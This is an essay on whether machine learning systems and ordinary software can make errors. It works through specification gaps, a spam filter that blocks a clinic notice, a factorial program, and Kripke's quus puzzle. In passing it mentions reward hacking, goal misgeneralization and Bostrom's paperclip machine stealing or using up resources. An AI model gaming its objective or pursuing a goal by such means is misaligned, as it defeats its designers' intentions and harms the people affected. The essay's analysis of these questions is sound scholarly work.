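# Whether machine learning systems make errors when their outputs diverge from their designers' goals

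## What an output can be judged against

In machine learning, a computer uses many examples to derive a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. Mail filters, translation programs and chatbots are made this way. When one of them produces something its designers did not want, people commonly say that it made an error. Calling an output an error presupposes a standard of correctness, and a trained system can be judged against several, including the design of the hardware, the program code, the score that training improves, the wishes of the designers and the good of the people affected. One output can meet some of these standards and break others, so a dispute over whether a system erred is often a dispute over which standard counts. An older doubt is whether something that understands nothing can be mistaken at all.

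### How training produces behaviour

Suppose a company wants a mail filter that blocks mail the user does not want. The company has no record of what users want, but it has a log of several million past messages that records whether each recipient clicked "report spam". Its programmers write a formula that combines features of a message (its words, its sender, the number of links in it) with thousands of adjustable numbers, the *weights*, to produce a score *p* between 0 and 1. The score is an estimate of the probability that the recipient will report the message. The programmers also write a rule that blocks any message scoring above 0.8.

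Training then sets the weights. For each message in the log, the training code computes a loss, which is −ln *p* if the recipient reported the message and −ln(1 − *p*) if not. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the message was reported and 2.30 if it was not. The code repeatedly shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. The average loss is the *training objective*, the number that training raises or lowers. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes training in general as this kind of gradual adjustment. In reinforcement learning, where a system receives points for its actions, the objective is a reward, and training raises it.

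Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line. If the filter blocks messages that combine a link with the word "confirm", it does so because weights with this effect lowered the loss, and the programmers may not know about it. The same is true on a far larger scale of neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple connected units. Their weights are the strengths of the connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of AI capabilities and risks, states that the patterns each layer responds to are learned in training rather than specified by a programmer. It also states that algorithms adjust the weights "when the model makes mistakes". A mistake here can only be a poor result on the training objective. Engineers routinely talk this way, and when they do, they have already chosen one of several standards for judging an output.

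### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

A specification is a statement of what a system should do. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) use Ortega and Maini's (2018) distinction between the *ideal specification*, which is what the designer intended, and the *design specification*, which is what the designer implements. The scheme also includes the *revealed specification*, which Rudner and Toner define as the behaviour people observe once the system is in use.

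For the mail filter, the ideal specification is to stop every message this user does not want and no others. The design specification is to predict clicks on "report spam" with the lowest average loss over the log, and to block any message that scores above 0.8. The revealed specification is the pattern of blocking and delivering in the finished filter's behavior. A *specification gap* is any difference between any two of these.

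The ideal and design specifications differ because people's clicks don't always match what they want. Some people report newsletters that they signed up for and later tired of, while others delete unwanted mail without reporting it. The two specifications also differed for an Amazon tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Rudner and Toner recount that the tool was trained on résumés of people Amazon had hired before, so it favoured candidates who resembled past hires, whereas the company wanted strong candidates. It gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". (It is unclear how far Amazon used the tool in practice.) The tool seems to have matched its design specification fairly well, and the problem was the choice of that specification.

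Often nobody can write down the real goal. Some intentions lack a simple formal statement, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes, so designers have to convey them through examples or human feedback. Proxies also have advantages. *The governance misspecification problem*, which applies the three specifications to law, gives the example of speed limits. "Drive safely" is closer to what lawmakers want, but drivers can follow "Speed Limit 55", and police can enforce it, far more consistently. When a system scores well on a proxy without doing what its designers intended, researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming.

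A gap between the design and revealed specifications has other causes. Training may stop before the loss is as low as it could be. More often, the weights fit the log well but perform poorly on new mail because of *distribution shift*, a difference between the training inputs and later ones. Kenton and colleagues point out that many different models can reach a low loss on the training data, and on held-back data of the same kind, yet perform differently elsewhere. The designers therefore cannot tell from a low loss which of these models they have. In one kind of failure under distribution shift, called goal misgeneralization, the system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

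Users notice the remaining gap, between the ideal and revealed specifications. It need not be the sum of the other two, since a badly trained filter might happen to deliver the newsletters that a better-trained one would have blocked. Researchers also disagree over which gap to call "misspecification". Kenton and colleagues reserve the term for the gap between ideal and design, which they call a mistake made by the designer, so their usage already assigns blame. *The governance misspecification problem* applies it whenever the revealed specification departs from the ideal one, whatever the cause.

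### One blocked email

Maria's clinic emails her that her appointment has moved from Tuesday to Thursday. The notice goes out through a bulk mailing service and contains a link marked "confirm now". The spam filter learned from a log that includes a hundred messages identical to this one on every feature it measures. Nearly all of them were advertisements, and recipients reported ninety of the hundred. The filter gives the notice a score of 0.9 and blocks it. That evening Maria finds it in her junk folder, reads it and does not report it. By then the receptionist has already phoned her about the change.

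Computer scientists have a general definition of correctness that can be applied to this block. *Exploiting Errors for Efficiency* (Stanley-Marbell, Alaghi and colleagues, 2018) treats a computation *f* as a set of pairs (*i*, *o*) of inputs and outputs, and its specification *f*\* as the set of pairs that developers and users find acceptable. The computation is correct if every pair in *f* is also in *f*\*. For the filter, *i* is a message and *o* is "block" or "deliver". People still have to choose *f*\*, and until they do, the question of whether the filter erred has no answer.

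The output can first be judged against the hardware design. The chips added and multiplied as their makers intended, so there was no physical fault, which Alan Turing called an error of functioning. He called a false output an error of conclusion. By Stanley-Marbell and colleagues' definition, even a fault would not have been enough for an error. If a bad memory cell had changed the score from 0.90 to 0.89, the filter would still have blocked the notice, as its program required. They call such a fault *masked*.

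The training code also ran as written and contained no bug, such as swapping the reported and unreported messages. One can also treat the finished program as its own specification, so that *f*\* is *f*. Stanley-Marbell and colleagues describe this as the standard assumption in computing, and it makes sense for an engineer who wants a cheaper chip to reproduce an existing program's results. But by that standard the filter is correct by definition, and only a disturbance while it runs could produce an error.

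The result is less obvious when the filter is judged against its training objective. The clinic's notice on its own counts against the filter, since a score of 0.9 for an unreported message gives a loss of 2.30. But the objective is an average, and messages that share all their measured features must get the same score. For a group in which recipients reported 90 per cent of messages, a score of 0.9 gives the lowest average loss, 0.33. Lowering the score to 0.5 would have let the notice through, but it would have raised the average loss to 0.69. So the filter did as well on these messages as the objective allows. The data scientist Stephanie Kirmer makes the corresponding point about chatbots in *What Does It Mean When Machine Learning Makes a Mistake?* She argues that users will see a fluent paragraph about the moon being made of green cheese as a mistake, but that it isn't one if the training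 goal was text that reads as if a human had written it.

The block was an error when judged against the recorded label, because the filter treated the notice as a message Maria would report and the log entry reads "not reported". Engineers apply this standard day to day. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), a guide to building language-processing software, defines error analysis as the manual examination of cases where output diverged from annotation, which here means the recorded label. The standard is practical because anyone can check it, but it is only as reliable as the records. If Maria had pressed "report spam" by accident, the same block would have counted as a success, even though the filter and her wishes would have been the same.

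The designers wanted to stop mail that the user does not want. Maria wanted the notice, so blocking it went against their intention. The block did not harm her interests, though, because she already knew about the new time from the telephone call. A message can also be unwanted but in the user's interest. Maria might prefer never to see a final demand for an unpaid electricity bill, for example, even though she badly needs to read it. Kenton and colleagues list instructions, expressed intentions, preferences and well-being among the things designers might try to align a system with, and they treat the choice as a normative question that engineering does not settle.

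### Who or what erred

People who talk about "AI errors" often fail to separate three questions: whether something went wrong, by which standard, and who or what made the error. The block was wrong by both the label and the designers' intention, but that doesn't establish whether the filter or somebody else made the error.

The fault could also lie elsewhere. The designers chose clicks as a stand-in for what users want. A programmer set the threshold at 0.8, and the same weights would have let the notice through at 0.95. Perhaps the team should have given the filter another feature, such as whether the user had ever written to the sender. *The Role of Normware in Trustworthy and Explainable AI* (2018) divides software makers' faults into implementation faults, which are ordinary bugs, and design faults, which arise when designers fail to consider some situation. Blocking the clinic's notice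 looks like a design fault, but that classification already assumes that the makers are at fault.

In January 2016 Google Translate began to render "Russia" as "Mordor", the evil realm of Tolkien's novels, when translating from Ukrainian into Russian. It had picked this up from the way some Ukrainians wrote after the annexation of Crimea. *Miscomputation in software* (Petricek 2017) presents an imaginary class discussion of the case. One student holds that this was no real error, because the program followed the specification of its learning algorithm. Another replies that the specification must have been to translate accurately, but is told that this is a marketing slogan. A third proposes to look at the repair. On this view, if Google had to change the algorithm, the designers had failed to think the specification through, but if Google only removed some offending text, the program itself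 contained no error. A classmate finds it strange that the nature of an error should depend on how somebody later fixed it. This objection seems sound, because Google could have repaired the same output in either way, and its choice would have depended on cost and convenience as much as on where the fault lay.

Two positions on what it takes to err underlie these disagreements. According to one, a system can err only by a standard that it understands. A clerk who puts a letter in the wrong tray has understood the instruction and failed to carry it out, so the failure is the clerk's own. The filter has no concept of a clinic or an appointment. Its weights and the features of the message produced its score, and on this view, calling the filter mistaken is shorthand for saying that the people around it did not get what they wanted.

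According to the other position, an outside standard is enough. People call a thermometer's reading wrong without asking whether the thermometer understands temperature. Much engineering practice fits this view. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested the safety of learning systems in small simulated worlds and judged each system by a performance measure it had no access to. Kenton and colleagues call an untrue output an error, not a deception, if it brings the system no benefit such as a higher reward, and they don't first ask whether the system has intentions. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) states that language models work by statistical inference without awareness or understanding, but still discusses their "truthfulness errors". This usage shows that the outside standard is workable, but it doesn't refute someone who holds that "error" is a convenient figure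 of speech when applied to machines.

Both sides can accept every verdict on Maria's email, including that blocking it went against what the designers wanted. They disagree about whether the filter itself can ever err or only people can.

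## A factorial program: whether ordinary software can malfunction

The spam filter got its weights from training, so no programmer chose them. In ordinary software, a programmer writes every instruction, so it should be easier to say where a fault lies. Some philosophers have concluded that the fault always lies with the hardware or the people who designed the program, and that software itself cannot malfunction.

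### Two kinds of mistake

Turing (1950), in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, answered several objections to the idea of a thinking machine, including the claim that machines cannot make mistakes. His paper proposes a test, the imitation game, in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. According to the objection, the interrogator could identify the machine by its perfect arithmetic. Turing replied that a machine built for the game would get some sums wrong on purpose. In his own sample of questions and answers, the sum of 34957 and 70764 is given as 105621, which is 100 too low. He does not comment on this, but a machine that gave that answer could be doing just what its designers wanted.

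Turing suspected that the objection confused errors of functioning, which are physical faults, with errors of conclusion, which are false outputs and can occur only if the output signals have some meaning. Philosophers like to discuss abstract machines, which are mathematical fictions with no parts to wear out. By definition, an abstract machine does whatever its instructions prescribe, so it cannot make errors of functioning, and Turing granted that in this sense machines never make mistakes. But its output can still be false. If the instructions are to type "0 = 1" repeatedly, the machine will follow them perfectly and type a falsehood every time.

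### Three runs of one program

In *On malfunctioning software* (2015), Floridi, Fresco and Primiero use the example of a short C program that computes factorials. The factorial of 5, written 5!, is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1 by convention.

```
long factorial(int n)
{
  if (n == 0)
    return 1;
  else
    return (n * factorial(n-1));
}
```

In C, `int` and `long` are two types of whole number. Given 0, the program returns 1. Given any other number *n*, it runs itself on *n* − 1 and multiplies the result by *n*. So factorial(5) runs the program on 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The last run returns 1, and the program multiplies that by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn to get 120, which is correct.

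factorial(13) should return 6,227,020,800. On some systems, including Windows, a `long` has 32 bits and can hold numbers only up to 2,147,483,647. C leaves the result of exceeding this limit undefined. Typically the computer keeps only the lowest 32 bits of the product, which amounts to subtracting a multiple of 4,294,967,296 (2³²). The program then returns 1,932,053,504 without any warning. For 14 it returns a smaller number, 1,278,945,280, and from 34 onwards it returns 0.

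When someone runs factorial(−1), the program calls itself on −2, then −3, and so on, moving further from 0, where it would stop. Each unfinished call takes up a little memory, and the program typically crashes when the memory set aside for these calls runs out.

The hardware works as designed in both cases, so neither failure is an error of functioning. If someone reads 1,932,053,504 as the value of 13!, the output is an error of conclusion. The crash seems to be neither, because the program produces no false output.

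Floridi and colleagues list the stages of producing this program, and going through them can show where each fault lies. The specification is to obtain the factorial of an integer. The programmer then defines a function from integers to integers, designs an algorithm, writes it in C and runs it on a physical machine.

The fault in factorial(13) arose when the programmer translated an algorithm for integers of any size into code for integers that fit in a `long`. The algorithm is correct, since anyone who follows it on paper will get 6,227,020,800. It would also have given the right answer in a language with integers of unlimited size. C isn't broken either, because its limits are documented. The specification may also be at fault, because the code would have met one that asked only for the factorials of 0 to 12.

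The problem with factorial(−1) is in the specification, which asks for the factorial of an integer. The number −1 is an integer but has no factorial. At *n* = 0, the rule *n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1)! would require that 1 = 0 × (−1)!, which no value of (−1)! satisfies, so no program could meet this specification. If the specification had excluded negative numbers, the fault would lie with the user who typed −1, or perhaps with the programmer for not checking the input.

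An earlier paper, *Miscomputation* (Fresco and Primiero, 2013), sorts such faults into four kinds. A *mistake* is a conceptual error, such as a specification whose requirements contradict one another. A *failure* occurs when one stage does not satisfy the stage before it, for example when code departs from its algorithm. A *slip* is an error in writing the code that breaks the rules of the language, such as a missing bracket or a variable that never receives a value. An *operational malfunction* is a physical fault that occurs while the program runs, which Turing called an error of functioning. On this scheme, factorial(−1) looks like the result of a mistake and factorial(13) like the result of a failure. If an overheated memory chip made factorial(5) return 121, that would be an operational malfunction. Fresco and Primiero count all four as miscomputations, but they hold that the computing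 system itself makes the error only in an operational malfunction.

### The argument that copies cannot malfunction

Floridi and colleagues develop this last point into an argument about software in general. They begin with physical artefacts, which can go wrong in two ways.

An artefact *dysfunctions* if it does its job less reliably or less effectively than one can justifiably expect of things of its type. A starter motor with a few missing teeth dysfunctions because it sometimes fails to start the car, and a cracked windscreen wiper dysfunctions because it leaves streaks. A cheap dart gun that often misses does not dysfunction if other guns of the same type miss as often. Likewise, if a whole model of ballpoint pen writes poorly because it is badly designed, one shouldn't say that a particular pen of that model dysfunctions, since it writes as well as one can expect of that model.

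An artefact *misfunctions* if it can do its job but has an undesirable and avoidable side effect. Floridi and colleagues give the example of a film camera that takes good pictures but overheats and may burn the user. A side effect is avoidable if comparable products can do the same job without it. By this test, an oven that scorches the kitchen floor misfunctions, but a petrol car that pollutes does not, as long as drivers have no comparable alternative. A whole model can misfunction as well as a single item, since every camera of one model may overheat.

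A program is a type, and the copies on people's computers are its tokens, or instances. A copy would dysfunction only if it were less reliable or effective than other copies of the same program. But the copies contain the same instructions, so on working hardware they all compute the same function. If one copy does worse because of a failing memory chip, the fault is in the hardware. If the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, mistranslates correct source code, Floridi and colleagues attribute the fault to the compiler. The compiler is also software, so the same argument applies to it.

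Every copy may be wrong in the same way. Suppose a programmer means to multiply *x* by *y* but writes *x* + *y*. Floridi and colleagues hold that one should judge each copy against *x* + *y*, the function the code expresses, and by that standard every copy works. The error is in the design, and only the designer is responsible for it. By this reasoning, a copy of the factorial program that returns 1,932,053,504 is in the same position as the ballpoint pen.

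The argument about misfunction is similar. In 2008 the makers of the online game EVE Online released an update that used a file named boot.ini, the same name as a file the operating system needs to start. Several thousand computers would not start after installing the update. Floridi and colleagues deny that any single copy of the update misfunctioned, because there were no normal copies to compare it with. They allow that a program as a whole can misfunction, in a loose sense, if another program does the same job without the side effect. They imagine a version of Microsoft Word that restarts whenever a user types some text, then switches to a right-to-left language, then indents, while OpenOffice Writer handles the same steps without trouble. Even then, they trace the problem to design or specification.

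Much of this depends on which type the program is compared with. Floridi and colleagues concede that a camera model that never took pictures might count as dysfunctioning when compared with cameras in general. One could equally compare the factorial program with factorial programs in general, and it would then count as unreliable for inputs above 12. Copies are immune to dysfunction in this argument only because its standard is the code rather than the job somebody wanted done. A defender can reply that this is the right standard for a *copy*, since we can hardly expect a copy to do better than its original. That seems correct, but it leaves open whether the original program malfunctions or its designer merely made a mistake.

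### Whether a machine can miscompute

In *Mechanistic miscomputation* (2014), the philosopher of computation Joe Dewhurst objected to the broad use of "miscomputation" in the 2013 taxonomy. He argued that someone else's error cannot make a machine in good physical order miscompute. He adopts the mechanistic account of computation, on which a computer is a mechanism that transforms strings of digits according to a rule, and no part of it understands the rule or what the digits stand for. If a programmer wants to multiply but writes the instruction *x* + *y*, the machine has no access to that intention. It computes correctly when it adds, and the mistake is the programmer's.

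At that time Dewhurst still accepted that a hardware fault could produce a miscomputation, but *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* (Dewhurst 2020) withdraws this too. His example is an AND gate, a circuit that gives a high output voltage only if both inputs are high. It adds the two input voltages and compares the sum with a threshold. If the gate becomes so sensitive that one high input is enough, it behaves as an OR gate. Dewhurst agrees that the gate is a malfunctioning component, but denies that it miscomputes, because the rule a mechanism follows is the one embodied in its physical structure. That structure has changed, and the gate follows the new rule as exactly as it followed the old one. If the damage is so bad that the machine produces nothing, it has stopped computing rather than miscomputed.

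Dewhurst also has a practical reason for dropping the term "miscomputation", which is that programming errors and manufacturing defects need different diagnoses and repairs, so using one word for both can mislead. He does not want to ban it from casual use. He concedes that philosophers who think computation is essentially about representing things might count some misrepresentations as miscomputations, although he rejects that view of computation.

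The 2014 argument is persuasive within its scope because it separates the programmer's error from the machine's behaviour. Its extension to hardware is harder to accept. If the rule is whatever the physical structure embodies, a computer can never compute wrongly, and calling a computation correct is uninformative. The extension also gives an awkward account of brief faults. When a stray particle briefly flips one bit, the extension implies that the machine adopted a new rule and then returned to the old one, whereas an engineer would say that it departed from its rule once. For most purposes, the dispute makes little difference. Dewhurst and his opponents agree that the gate needs replacing, but they disagree about whether its fault is a fault *in computation*.

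### Complete control and self-contained software

Floridi and colleagues trace failures to the hardware or to people's errors, as does Dewhurst. De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, argue that the case against software malfunction relies on two false assumptions. The first, "complete control", is that engineers fully determine a machine's behaviour through the software they write. De Haas and Houkes point out that software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably. The second, "self-containedness", is that software is a self-contained unit. They observe that many people and many intermediate steps now contribute to making and running it. A digital product's performance can therefore vary, often for the worse, without a hardware failure or a design error.

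Even the factorial program's output depends on the system it is compiled for. Many Linux systems give a `long` 64 bits instead of 32, so the same C code returns 6,227,020,800 for 13 and remains correct up to 20!. The same text therefore produces a right answer on one computer and a wrong answer on another, though both computers work correctly. Floridi and colleagues could reply that the two compiled versions belong to different types, but giving this reply whenever two copies differ would make their thesis true by definition. They could also reply that the programmer should have allowed for the smaller size. That is fair for such a well-known limit, but less convincing for a large program that depends on hundreds of components written by other people, some of which will change after its release. In *Can’t software malfunction?* (2025), de Haas concludes that there is generally no single,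 clear answer to what failed, why it failed, or who, if anyone, could have anticipated the failure.

The objection to complete control is weaker as a reply to Floridi and colleagues, because a fault can be a design error even if the engineer is unable to find it. The difficulty of finding faults does affect responsibility, however. De Haas and Houkes note that the argument they criticise would give software engineers more extensive responsibilities than the makers of other artefacts, and it seems harsh to blame an engineer for a fault that no available technique would have revealed.

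Some engineering practice assumes that running programs will fail. A speaker in Petricek's imaginary class recommends letting a program crash and having a supervising program restart it. The speaker argues that a large data centre will have unexpected hardware failures even if every software component is provably correct. Restarting would not help with factorial(−1), which crashes on every run. It helps only if something besides the code and the input contributed to the crash, so that the next run can go differently.

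When behaviour is learned, complete control is the first of the two assumptions to fail. A trained mail filter can be about as self-contained as the factorial program. Its makers can copy the weights to a thousand identical servers, and every copy will give the clinic's notice the same score of 0.9. No copy is less reliable than the rest, so the argument against dysfunction still applies. But the mistake in *x* + *y* can be traced to a symbol and the person who typed it, while the filter's weight for the word "confirm" came from training. Engineers lose control of ordinary software as it grows too large to check, but even a learned filter with only fifty weights has a rule that no engineer wrote. The designers did choose the log, the formula and the threshold, so one can still call a bad block a design error, though the term then covers much more than it did for a mistyped symbol.

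A filter is also not self-contained if each copy keeps learning from its own user's clicks. Maria's filter might come to block more wanted mail than her neighbour's, although both started from the same code and weights and run on sound hardware. Hers would then be less reliable than one can expect of its type, which is how Floridi and colleagues define dysfunction.

Turing had considered machines of roughly this kind. He wanted to allow for a machine whose builders cannot satisfactorily describe how it works because they built it largely by experiment. His second example of an error of conclusion was a machine that draws conclusions by scientific induction, generalising from observed cases. He wrote that such a method will occasionally lead to erroneous results. Some of the conclusions will be false even though the hardware may be sound and the method may be the best available.

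## An adding machine that answers 5: what fixes the function a machine computes

Turing's induction machine goes wrong when a new case does not fit the pattern of the old ones. But any set of old cases fits many patterns. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke asked what makes one of these patterns the one that a person or a machine is supposed to continue.

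### Addition and quaddition

Kripke's puzzle uses an invented function, quaddition or "quus". *x* quus *y* is *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. He imagines a person who has never added a number as large as 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. The person answers 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should be 5, because the person has always meant quus by "plus". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Kripke called this suggestion "absolutely wild", but held that if it is false, some fact about the person must refute it.

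The same puzzle arises for an office adding machine that has only ever handled numbers below 57. Someone enters 68 and 57, and it prints 5. Nobody disputes that the sum is 125, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* separates this arithmetical point from the question of what a symbol stands for. The machine's answer is an error if its "+" key stands for addition, but correct if the key stands for quaddition.

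The machine's past outputs do not determine which function the key stands for. The two functions agree on all 3,249 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56. More testing would not solve the problem, because if the machine has added correctly up to a million, the sceptic can define a new function that differs from addition above a million.

A commenter on Edward Feser's blog post *kripke contra computationalism* (2012) describes a pocket calculator that displays "Error" for very large sums, and asks whether it is failing to add or succeeding at an operation that includes the error message. Similarly, one can say that the factorial program fails above 12, or that it correctly computes the lowest 32 bits of every factorial.

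### What counts as a breakdown

Kripke applied the puzzle to machines in a long footnote and in lectures he gave in 1984. He was arguing against functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role in a system, whatever the system is made of. Functionalists often compare the mind to a program, since "carry one" can be the same step in a machine made of gears or circuits. They assume that something about a physical object determines which program it runs. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs Kripke's case against that assumption from a transcript of one lecture.

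The argument starts from the limits of real machines. An abstract machine with a fixed amount of memory can add numbers of any length, because it can work from the right-hand digit and remember only whether to carry 1. It can't do the same for multiplication, which takes unlimited memory. A physical machine also has parts that jam and wear out, so its actual outputs never match either function completely.

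To call something a breakdown, one must already have a program in mind, which Burgess regards as the most important point in Kripke's discussion. We therefore can't settle which function a machine computes by asking what it would compute if it never broke down. "Is malfunctioning" relates a machine to a program, whereas "weighs two kilos" describes the machine alone. Suppose a mechanic opens the adding machine and finds a worn gear that slips whenever a number reaches 57, so that the machine prints 5. The gear is damaged if the machine is running a program for addition, but it is working if the program is for quaddition, in which case a new gear that did not slip would be the defect.

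Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, argues that identifying the function a machine computes is circular. To find the function, we have to idealise the machine's behaviour by setting its breakdowns aside, but we can't tell which events are breakdowns unless we already know the function. Buechner concludes that the physical machine does not fix the function by itself, though functionalism requires it to.

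A physicist could describe the worn gear completely and predict every output without learning what the gear is supposed to do. Burgess notes that we must also choose how to read the machine's physical states as symbols. Dewhurst's undamaged AND gate computes AND if high voltage stands for 1, but OR if high voltage stands for 0.

People rarely notice this because most machines have designers. The manufacturer meant the office machine to add, so the slipping gear is a fault and 5 is an error. Kripke contrasts this with an object that "just fell from the sky", which nobody intended to do anything. Dewhurst would say that such an object follows the rule its structure embodies and so never miscomputes, whereas Kripke would say that its structure does not single out a rule. Both conclude that a machine's physics alone does not make any of its outputs a mistake.

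Kripke's argument is compatible with malfunctions being real. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* argues that an intended function is part of what makes something a telephone, so telephones really can malfunction, whatever concepts we apply to them. A malfunction can be real even if examining the machine alone wouldn't reveal it, just as examining a woman's body wouldn't reveal that she is a widow.

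### Attempts to do without the designers

Several readers of Feser's post, including a former programmer, replied that an engineer could inspect the circuits and see whether the machine adds or quadds. Like the mechanic who found the worn gear, the engineer could predict what the machine will print for 68 and 57 but could not tell from the hardware whether 5 was the right output.

A more careful reply appeals to dispositions, or how a thing would behave in various conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Simon Blackburn's comparison with a glass, which is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri though it will never get there. Likewise, a person or machine might be disposed to give the sum of numbers too large for it to handle. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could break there without any change in its nature, whereas a person would need a vastly larger brain to add such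 numbers. With that brain she might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean she has the potential to be world champion now.

Similarly, if the adding machine's ideal conditions include more memory, what it does with very large numbers will depend on how someone connects the new parts. An engineer who connects them so that the machine continues to add has already chosen addition as its function. If the ideal conditions are those without malfunctions, Buechner's circularity problem applies again. In *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, Stabler (1987) argued that the standard account of physical computation can avoid Kripke's criticisms without circularity.

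Even if Stabler is right, systematic errors remain a problem for an account based on dispositions alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone who never carries and so gives 28 for 19 + 19. Her answers perfectly match the function of addition without carrying. If a factory omits the carrying circuit from an adding machine, it will also print 28, even in the best possible conditions. Its buyers will rightly say that it gets the sum wrong, but its dispositions provide no basis for saying so.

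Others hold that addition is the right interpretation because it is simpler than quaddition. Kripke answered that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that a human measure would itself need interpreting. Followers of the philosopher David Lewis therefore appeal to *natural* functions, which mark divisions in reality whether or not anyone finds them simple. Burgess compares these functions to the planes along which a crystal splits, even when the diamond-cutter's taps are few and imprecise. In the same way, a few sums might be enough to pick out addition, though Burgess himself finds this hard to believe.

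Naturalness is a poor standard for machines if it overrides what their makers wanted. A car park's payment machine may add up hourly charges until they reach a daily maximum, then charge the maximum however long the car stays. Plain addition is the more natural function, but the machine is not malfunctioning when it stops adding. Naturalness is more plausible as a way to choose among functions that all fit the makers' intentions.

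Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, proposes that we can say Jones means addition by "+" if his answers agree with the community's often enough and his mistakes are not bizarre. This fits the office machine well. *Kripkenstein*, a set of lecture slides, describes a student who buys textbooks for $68 and $57 and concludes that she owes $5. A bookshop would reject a till that gave the same answer. The sceptic can reply that the community has also added only finitely many numbers, so its past practice fits some variant of quaddition as well. Communities can also disagree. In a later article, *Does Kripke’s Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* (2018), Buechner extends the argument to all physical computers and asks which user of a computer gets to stipulate its function, but leaves the question open. He also rejects natural selection as a source of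 function, arguing that a different program could always have had equal survival value.

Relying on the designers also raises a problem, because Kripke's original puzzle is about what makes it true that people mean addition. The designers' intentions can fix the machine's function only if something fixes those intentions, and philosophers have not agreed on what does. But if nothing does, a person who answers 5 makes no error either, so the puzzle gives no special reason to doubt that machines make errors.

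### A network trained on small sums

Suppose that a team trains a small neural network to add, using only the 3,249 pairs of numbers below 57. After training, the network computes

*x* + *y* − *k* × max(0, *x* − 56)

where *k* is one of its weights and max(0, *x* − 56) is the larger of 0 and *x* − 56. For every training pair the last term is 0, so the network gives the right sum whatever the value of *k*. Changing *k* does not change the loss, so training on these pairs leaves *k* at its random starting value. For 68 and 57, the network's output is 125 − 12*k*. If *k* happens to be 0, it prints 125, and if *k* is 10, it prints 5. (With *k* at 10 it does not compute quaddition in general, since it gives 21 for 60 and 1.)

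The weights fix the network's answer for every pair of numbers, including 5 for 68 and 57. Whether 5 is an error depends on the standard. The training objective covers only the training pairs, so it gives no grounds for preferring 125. The team's intention does, because its members wanted a network that adds, and 5 is not the sum. This is true even if none of them ever thought about 68 and 57, since a general intention can cover cases that nobody has considered. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke as saying that people who add don't give themselves a separate instruction for each sum.

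*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) uses the puzzle to challenge the idea that language models can learn meanings from the way words occur in text. It argues that quus-like readings always fit past usage, so a model based solely on finite past uses cannot capture what an expression means. But people also learn "plus" from finitely many examples. If the argument works, examples alone do not fix a meaning for anyone, and a further argument is needed to show that this is a bigger problem for language models than for people.

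### Unintended readings of an instruction

The team might try to prevent such results by giving a machine an explicit instruction instead of examples. The sceptic in Kripke's book challenges explicit instructions too. If someone defines adding as putting two heaps of marbles together and counting them, the sceptic suggests that by "count" they meant "quount", which gives different results for large heaps. Any definition of "count" uses further words, which the sceptic can also reinterpret.

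Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, argue that this affects every rule or goal that people give to a machine. They discuss the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine, whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. It might steal them, and if its makers forbade theft, it might use up resources they needed for something else. No list of prohibitions would cover every case. Badea and Artus call such interpretations of a goal "not incorrect", though inappropriate. They add that the risk grows with a machine's power to affect the world. A surprising strategy can be harmless in a chess program but may not be in a program that manages medical treatment.

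Their claim that these readings are not incorrect is doubtful. The words "get as many paperclips as possible" don't exclude theft, but the person who said them almost certainly meant to exclude it, so stealing is an incorrect reading by the standard of what the speaker meant. Badea and Artus do establish that the words alone will not convey that standard. They recommend, among other things, teaching machines by showing rather than telling. This may work better in practice, but a set of demonstrations is finite, so it faces the quus puzzle, which also began with a finite set of examples.

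### Where the designers intended nothing

Suppose the team built its network for a children's game in which no number exceeds 56. Nobody considered larger numbers, but the program accepts them, and a child enters 68 and 57. If asked beforehand, one member of the team might have wanted 125, another might have wanted a message that the numbers are too big, and a third might not have cared. They share no general intention that covers the case. The same problem can arise with the mail filter. If Maria and her husband share an inbox and only he wants a newsletter, the designers' intention to stop unwanted mail does not settle whether the filter should block it.

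Nobody has decided whether 5 is acceptable here, so Stanley-Marbell and colleagues' definition of correctness doesn't determine whether it is correct. Overflow in C is different because it is undefined on purpose. A compiler may produce any result for it without breaking the language's rules, whereas the game's designers never gave such permission.

Designers may still find that they have a view once they see the output. Badea and Artus give the example of the "flying wedge" in American football. A whole team linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. No rule prohibited this, but it was dangerous and dull to watch, and it made brute strength matter more than skill, so the sport outlawed it. Badea and Artus suggest that people may not have realised how much they valued skill and flair until the tactic threatened them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia,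 the philosopher George Wilson holds more generally that what we mean by an expression "gets settled only over the course of time".

The first teams to use the wedge broke no rule, since a later ban does not turn an earlier play into a foul. But if players and spectators already cared about safety, the tactic went against something they wanted, even though nobody had written it down. The same distinction applies to the children's game. If the designers see the 5 and decide that the program should reject large numbers, any later 5 will be an error. The first 5 was already an error if they had always wanted the game never to show a child a false sum. If they had no such wish and just had to pick a policy, the first 5 was an output they came to dislike, and calling it an error would apply their decision retroactively.

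## Bacteria that swim into poisonous water: error without understanding

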